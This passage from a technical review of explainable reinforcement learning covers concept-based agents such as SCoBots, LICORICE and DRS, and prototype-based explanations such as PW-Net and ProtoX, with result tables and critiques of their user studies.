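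The deep agents received none of these rewards, so the gains in Kangaroo and Skiing don't show that concepts help an agent learn. A programmer with access to the objects' positions could give a deep agent the same rewards. The failed attempt in Skiing shows that a reward written in readable terms can still have an unintended result.

### What the design costs

To simulate an imperfect object extractor, Delfosse and colleagues hid 5% of the objects at random and shifted the positions by a few pixels. Performance dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo. They tested only the neural networks, though, and the trees may be more sensitive because a shift of one pixel can change which branch a tree follows. Some games also depend on things that aren't objects with a position, such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

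The number of possible relations grows quickly with the number of objects. Unguided SCoBots took 25 hours to train on Seaquest. After the researchers removed some concepts, training took about 9 hours, compared with 11 for a deep agent. But a person can also remove information the agent needs. In Boxing, the guided agent no longer received the boxers' previous positions, so it couldn't tell how fast they were moving, which may be why its score fell from 97.1 to 69.0.

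Removing the relations altogether harmed the tree-based agents in six of the nine games, but it harmed the networks only in Seaquest. A network can subtract one height from another by itself, but a tree of this kind compares one number at a time with a fixed threshold, so it can't directly test whether the ball is above the paddle. It has to test whether the paddle is below 100 and the ball is above 100, then repeat the test for many other heights. If a relation is missing, the tree becomes longer or plays worse.

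Delfosse and colleagues illustrate their decision trees mainly with the path for a single game state, and they list shallower trees as future work. A path of ten questions is easy to follow, but a tree of that depth can have 1,024 end points, so a user can check one decision without being able to understand the whole policy. The Pong shortcut was easy to find because it affected ordinary play, but a bad rule for a rare situation could go unnoticed in a branch that nobody checks.

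### Learning concepts from a few labelled frames

Outside Atari, a program usually can't read the concepts from memory, so the agent has to learn them from labelled examples. An earlier method, CPM, trains the concepts and the policy jointly and needs labels for every state the agent visits. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, reduce this to a few hundred or a few thousand labelled states. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

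1. The current agent plays, and the algorithm keeps a random selection of the states it visits, because consecutive frames are almost identical.
2. Several separately trained concept models label these states, and the algorithm sends the ones they disagree about most to an annotator.
3. The agent's concept network trains on all the labels collected so far.
4. The concept network is frozen, and the rest of the agent trains on the reward.

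If three of five models predict that a door is open and two that it's closed, their disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Repeating the steps matters because a better agent reaches new situations and must recognise the concepts in them too. As in ESP, the reward can't directly change the concepts, since the concept network is frozen in the last step.

The table gives the number of labelled states and the share of the reward earned by an agent that always receives the true concepts. PixelCartPole is Cart Pole played from images. The agent fetches a key to open a door in one grid world and avoids moving obstacles in the other.

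| Environment | Labels, CPM | Labels, LICORICE | Reward with perfect labels | Reward with GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 4 million | 500 | 100% | below 25% |
| DoorKey (grid world) | 4 million | 300 | 99% | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles (grid world) | 1 million | 300 | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing | 15 million | 3,000 | 100% | below 25% |
| Pong | 10 million | 5,000 | nearly 100% | below 25% |

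The reduction in the number of labels is large, but each label covers every concept in a state. Pong has seven concepts, so 5,000 labels contain 35,000 values, some of which require comparing several frames. The "perfect" labels came from the games' software, while human annotators would make mistakes.

Such mistakes can matter a lot. GPT-4o's labels were wrong 30% of the time in DoorKey and 87% in Pong. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do much better.

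Each part of LICORICE mattered in at least one environment. With only one round of labelling, the reward on PixelCartPole fell to 53%. Without the selection by disagreement, the reward on DynamicObstacles fell to 58%. Users can correct a concept while the agent acts. In DoorKey, changing only the concept for whether the door was open changed the agent's next action. But the policy that turns concepts into actions is a neural network, so LICORICE doesn't provide a readable rule like the one that exposed the problem in Pong.

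### Choosing concepts automatically

LICORICE still needs a person to decide which concepts to label. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) automates this choice with an algorithm called Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS). DRS starts from a list of candidate yes-or-no concepts. The list for Pong has 228, such as whether the ball is above a certain height.

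DRS uses the Q-values of an agent that is already trained. It measures how different two states are by the largest difference in Q-value for any action:

difference(s, s′) = largest value of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)| over all actions a

Suppose moving up is worth 5 in one state and 2 in another, and moving down is worth 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so each action's value differs by 3 between the states. If the selected concepts have the same values in both states, the agent can't tell the states apart and must treat them alike, even though the best action is up in the first and down in the second. DRS therefore looks for a small set of concepts that misses as few important differences between states as possible.

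Raman and colleagues prove that the loss in total reward is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest undetected difference and γ is the discount factor. With a typical γ of 0.99, this limit is 20,000 times ε, so the guarantee is weak in practice. In their experiments, they also relax one condition of the proof that DRS finds the smallest possible ε.

In tests that kept a quarter of the candidates and assumed perfect concept detection, DRS outperformed the best of three simpler selection rules by 159% on Cart Pole, 44% on an insulin-dosing simulation, 28% on a grid world and 5% on Boxing. It did poorly on Pong in these tests, but well when the agent had to detect the concepts from images.

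The experiments also tested agents with missing concepts. On a scale from 0 to 100, a Cart Pole agent with two concepts never scored above 38, however accurately it detected them. Two yes-or-no answers distinguish at most four situations, which is too few to balance a pole. With three concepts detected at 95% accuracy, the agent scored 77.

DRS probably wouldn't have prevented the Pong shortcut. It learns from states that occur in ordinary play, where the enemy's paddle is almost always level with the ball, so a concept about the paddle would separate these states nearly as well as one about the ball.

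### Concepts without human labels

In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) create concepts from the agent's own estimates of expected reward. Their post-hoc method divides each measurement, such as the speed of descent in Lunar Lander, into ranges at the points where the expected reward changes most. It then searches for a combination of these ranges that matches when a given neuron is active. One neuron was active almost exactly when both of the spacecraft's legs touched the ground. Another matched a formula with five conditions, including high altitude and fast sideways movement, which is much harder to summarise. The method worked less well on larger networks, so Jiang and colleagues analysed a small one.

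*Prism* (2026) builds numbered concepts into an agent that plays the board game Go. The agent assigns each position to a concept, and the concept influences its move. The agent won every game against GnuGo, a conventional Go program. When the researchers replaced its moves with random ones wherever concept C16 was active (15.4% of positions), its win rate fell to 51.8%. Doing the same for C47, the most common concept (33.0% of positions), lowered its win rate by only 9.4 percentage points. The test identifies positions where good moves matter most, but it doesn't show that C16 corresponds to an idea a Go player would recognise, because random moves in those positions would do damage either way.

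Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, puts named concepts in a world model for a robot arm. The concepts mostly record which objects are in the scene, and the model predicted them with an average accuracy of 91.9%. This figure may overstate how well the model recognizes objects, because a model that always predicts "absent" is usually right about a rare object. The design also includes an unnamed channel, since no list of concepts covers everything the robot needs, and this channel can carry information the user never sees.

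### Few tests with people

As in most research on explainable reinforcement learning, the main experiments on SCoBots, LICORICE and DRS didn't test the explanations on users. In the LICORICE and DRS experiments, software simulated the person who corrects the concepts. Delfosse and colleagues themselves removed the SCoBots' concepts and wrote the extra rewards. They also found the Pong shortcut in a system they had built, so another user might not have noticed it in the tree.

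## Reinforcement learning agents that explain by example situations

SCoBots and ESP agents need someone to write formulas for relations or outcomes. Such formulas are hard to write for an agent that drives a car from images, but almost anyone can pick out a picture of a left turn. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) uses such pictures to explain an already trained agent. Its Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net) computes each action from the current state's similarity to a few example states, called prototypes.

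### From a road to a steering command

A deep agent usually has an *encoder*, which turns the state into a vector z, and a final linear layer, which turns z into an action. The Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net) keeps the encoder and replaces the final layer. A person chooses example states and sets the weights that connect them to the actions. *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, ecosyste.ms' copy of the software's documentation, describes a driving agent whose examples stand for turning left, turning right, accelerating and braking.

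Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions* (2023), set out the calculation. Each example has its own small *projection network*, which converts z into a vector that PW-Net can compare with the example's vector. PW-Net scores the match with ProtGNN's similarity formula, ln((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where d is the distance between the two vectors and ε is a tiny constant. The action is then

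action = sum over its examples of (weight × similarity)

Suppose steering runs from −1 (hard left) to +1 (hard right), and ε is 0.0001. The current road is closer to the left-turn example than to the right-turn example:

| Example | d² | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.5 | 1.10 | −1 | −1.10 |
| Right turn | 4 | 0.22 | +1 | +0.22 |

The steering command is −0.88, so the car turns sharply left, and the user can see that the left-turn example is responsible. The similarities can also distinguish two reasons for driving straight. If d² were 100 for both examples, both similarities would be about 0.01 and the steering would be 0 because the road resembled neither example. If d² were 0.5 for both, the steering would also be 0, but this time because two strong matches cancelled out.

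### What the wrapper changes

Training adjusts only the projection networks, which learn to reproduce the original agent's actions, while the encoder, the examples and the weights stay fixed. PW-Net is therefore not jointly trained, and training it to explain can't improve or damage the encoder. But the wrapped agent uses the examples to choose its actions, so its explanation is part of the computation, as with a SCoBot whose decision tree plays the game.

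PW-Net's explanations apply to the wrapped agent, which doesn't always act like the original. In experiments by Borzillo and colleagues, PW-Net matched the original agent's action 88.9% of the time in Pong. Its average reward was 218.6 in Car Racing, against 218.4 for the original, and 10.7 in Pong, against 11.9. Kenny and colleagues report that wrapping doesn't reduce performance, which is consistent with the Car Racing result, but the Pong result shows a small loss.

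### Similar looks and similar behaviour

*ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) had already explained agents with example states, but it learns the examples from recordings of the agent's states and actions, without needing the agent's internal layers. It leaves the agent in place and trains a second model to imitate it, then explains that second model. Ragodos and colleagues report that the imitation closely matches the agent.

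ProtoX distinguishes *visual similarity*, where two states look alike, from *scenario similarity*, where the agent takes the same action in both for similar reasons. In Super Mario, for example, a pipe sticking up from the ground looks nothing like a hole, but Mario has to jump over both.

This distinction matters less for image classification because the label describes what the picture shows. Two photographs of the same woodpecker species usually share visible features, and the species stays the same if the bird moves slightly. An agent's correct action can change even when the screen barely changes. Mario should keep running when he is one step from the edge of a hole, but jump when he reaches it. An explanation based on appearance alone would match the state at the edge with the one just before it, where the agent took a different action.

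Similarity of behaviour alone would also make a poor explanation. If all states in which Mario jumps counted as similar, the explanation would be "he jumps because this is a state for jumping", which is no better than FLINT's "cat" attribute. ProtoX therefore tries to combine both kinds of similarity.

ProtoX first trains an encoder on groups of four states. Two are close together in time and led to the same action. The third is also close in time but led to a different action, and the fourth comes from much earlier or later. Training brings the encodings of the first two together and pushes the others away. ProtoX then freezes the encoder and trains an added linear layer together with the examples to predict the agent's actions. A penalty discourages this layer from changing the distances between states, so it can bring a state with a pipe closer to one with a hole without completely rearranging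 the states.

The similarity to an example is exp(−0.05 × distance), which gives 0.61 for a distance of 10 and 0.14 for a distance of 40. ProtoX adds up the weighted similarities for each action and predicts the action with the highest total. When Mario stood in front of a pipe, "right and jump" had the highest total, 27.8, based on examples with a pipe, a hole and a question-mark brick. Ragodos and colleagues also looked up the 30 states closest to one in which Mario jumps over a hole. The states found before the linear layer showed other jumps over a hole, while those found after it included a green pipe.

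However, the recordings show what the agent did but not why. Mario jumps over a pipe to get past it but jumps at a question-mark brick to hit it. ProtoX can learn that both situations call for a jump, but its training includes no check that the agent jumped for the same reason in both.

### Selecting examples from the agent's own experience

PW-Net needs a person who can recognise good examples. They are hard to recognise in Humanoid Standup, where the agent uses 17 motor controls to make a simulated body stand up and receives a long list of measurements instead of a picture. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) selects the examples automatically and then trains an ordinary PW-Net with them.

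The method runs the trained agent and records the encoder's vector and the action at every step. It labels each state by its action or, if the agent uses several controls at once, by the strongest control. In Car Racing, the labels are accelerate, brake, left and right. For the humanoid, the same label covers pushing a joint in either direction.

A one-layer network then maps the vectors to a new space, trained on two losses. The first uses a movable point for each action, called a *proxy*. It pulls states towards the proxy for their own action and pushes them away from the others. (The printed formula has its signs reversed and would do the opposite, presumably because of a misprint.)

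The second loss preserves the shape of the data. An encoder's vector has around 100 numbers, but the states an agent visits may lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called a *manifold*. The method approximates this surface with small flat patches, each made of a state and some of its nearest neighbours. A neighbour joins only if three dimensions still describe the whole patch well. The similarity of two states then depends on how far one lies from the other along the patch and how far it lies off the patch:

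similarity = 1/(1 + distance off²)⁴ × 1/(1 + distance along)^0.5

The exponents come from Vamshi and Yang's tests of these settings. A state one unit away along the patch has a similarity of 0.71, while a state one unit off the patch has a similarity of 0.06. If the similarities are the same when calculated in the other direction, training aims for distances of about 0.6 and 1.9 between these pairs in the new space. States that are close in a straight line but belong to different parts of the surface therefore move apart.

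After training, the method chooses the recorded state closest to each proxy, which gives one example per action. The next table shows the average rewards. In the fifth column, PW-Net learned its examples while it learned to act. In the last column, the examples were the centres of clusters of states with the same action.

| Environment | Original agent | PW-Net | PW-Net, automatic examples | PW-Net, jointly learned examples | Cluster centres |
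|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.6 | 220.7 | 220.9 | −10.2 | −1.6 |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.3 | 308.3 | 312.1 | 197.9 | −105.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.8 | 216.4 | 218.0 | 131.0 | −423.4 |
| Pong | 12.1 | 10.7 | 15.0 | 8.6 | −19.5 |
| Acrobot | −85.5 | −84.7 | −83.1 | – | – |
| Humanoid Standup | 74,931 | 74,980 | 75,113 | – | – |

With automatic examples, the wrapped agent did as well as the original agent or slightly better in every environment except Bipedal Walker, where the difference was negligible. It also did far better than decision trees made with VIPER, which scored −92.4 on Bipedal Walker and −423.2 on Lunar Lander. In Pong, it beat the original agent by almost three points, which means that it plays differently from the original and can't fully explain the original's behavior.

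The comparison with human choices is narrower than it appears in the table, because people had chosen PW-Net's examples only for Car Racing and Pong. Vamshi and Yang copied those two results from the earlier paper instead of running PW-Net again. In the other four environments, the examples came from simple rules, such as taking the average state for each action.

The table also leaves out Shared-PW-Net, which Borzillo and colleagues proposed in 2023. It learns a pool of examples that several actions can share and regularly replaces each one with the closest real state. It scored 219.4 in Car Racing and 13.0 in Pong, which weakens Vamshi and Yang's case for choosing the examples before training the wrapper. However, its driving differed more from the original agent's than PW-Net's did, with a mean squared error of 0.44 against 0.06.

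Some agents learn their examples from reward rather than by imitating a trained agent. In *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020), the agent selects example states from its own experience and matches ordinary neural networks on standard control tasks. ProtoSAC, the agent in *This State Looks Like That* (2026), gives each example a range of likely actions and mixes these according to how similar the current state is to each example. It matched the standard version of its algorithm on eight control tasks. An agent can therefore learn to act and learn its examples together without earning less reward, although these agents were tested on different tasks from most agents in the table.

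### Predicting when the car will fail

Kenny and colleagues tested PW-Net on users and found that it helped them judge when to trust the agent and perform their task better than standard explanation methods or no explanation. Vamshi and Yang ran a similar study with their automatic examples in Car Racing. Two groups of 25 people each saw 20 situations and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely. One group also saw the example pictures, while the other read that the car had learned from "millions of simulations" but that no explanation was available.

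The car drove safely in all ten situations from the normal game and failed in all ten from a modified version with new road types and red obstacles. The two groups gave similar safety ratings for the normal game. For the modified version, the group with pictures gave lower, more accurate ratings, while the other group tended to overestimate safety.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Every familiar scene was safe and every unfamiliar one ended in failure, so participants could score perfectly by rating anything unusual as dangerous. The pictures may have helped simply by showing what a normal road looks like. A better study would have shown the control group ordinary driving scenes that the agent didn't use as examples, and would have included unfamiliar roads that the car could handle. Mentioning millions of simulations may also have made the other group more confident.

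Participants also rated how well each example represented its action. They rated the automatically selected and human-chosen examples about equally for acceleration, and slightly preferred the human-chosen ones for the other actions. Vamshi and Yang didn't test people on the four environments whose states are lists of measurements, where automatic selection is most useful.

### Choices that depend on the past or a plan

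An agent without memory chooses its action from the current state alone, so if that state contains everything that matters, comparing single states is enough to choose the action. But it may not be enough to explain the action to a person. For example, a single frame of Pong doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling. ProtoX treats the last few frames as one state, which avoids this problem in its calculations, but users need to see all those frames too.

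An agent with memory is harder to explain. As Saulières notes, many agents receive only partial information about their surroundings, and some use recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier steps. Such an agent may turn left at a junction one time and right another because it has already explored one of the corridors. PW-Net could compare the memory as part of the encoder's vector, but a picture of the junction wouldn't show why the agent chose that direction.

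Examples also have trouble explaining actions that are part of a plan. ESP's Tug of War agent bought only one building, apparently to save money for a later attack. An example of another moment when it saved money would show that it tends to do this, but not what the money was for. A clip of what happened after the example might help a user guess the purpose, but PW-Net doesn't use later events when it compares states, so the clip wouldn't show part of the reason for the action. ESP's predictions are better suited to explaining this kind of choice.

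### Similar to the encoder or to a person

PW-Net doesn't require similar vectors to come from states that look alike. The original agent computed its steering as a weighted sum of the numbers in z, so a projection network can easily recover the intended steering from z and discard everything else about the road. Any state in which the agent steered equally hard to the left would then closely match the left-turn example, and the explanation "this looks like a left turn" would mean only that the agent was about to turn left.

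The rewards in the table are consistent with this, since human choices, automatic choices and average states all led to similar performance. The poor results for cluster centres seem to contradict it, but Shared-PW-Net started from cluster centres and performed well, so those results may have another cause. One could test the idea directly by replacing an example with a state that looks different but led to the same action, then retraining the wrapper. If the wrapper's actions barely changed, the picture shown to users would have had little influence on its decisions.

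People also have trouble with learned examples in image classification, where appearance matters more. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment* evaluated several methods that learn prototypes, partly through a user study, and concluded that their prototypes are still far from definite explanations.

Even when an example matches well, the user still has to work out which part of the picture mattered. A left-turn example may match because of the bend, the car's position on the road or its speed. In September 2026, MIT News described a newer wrapper for self-driving cars, the Concept-Wrapper Network, which explains the car's decisions with concepts instead of example situations, so the explanation can name the relevant property directly.
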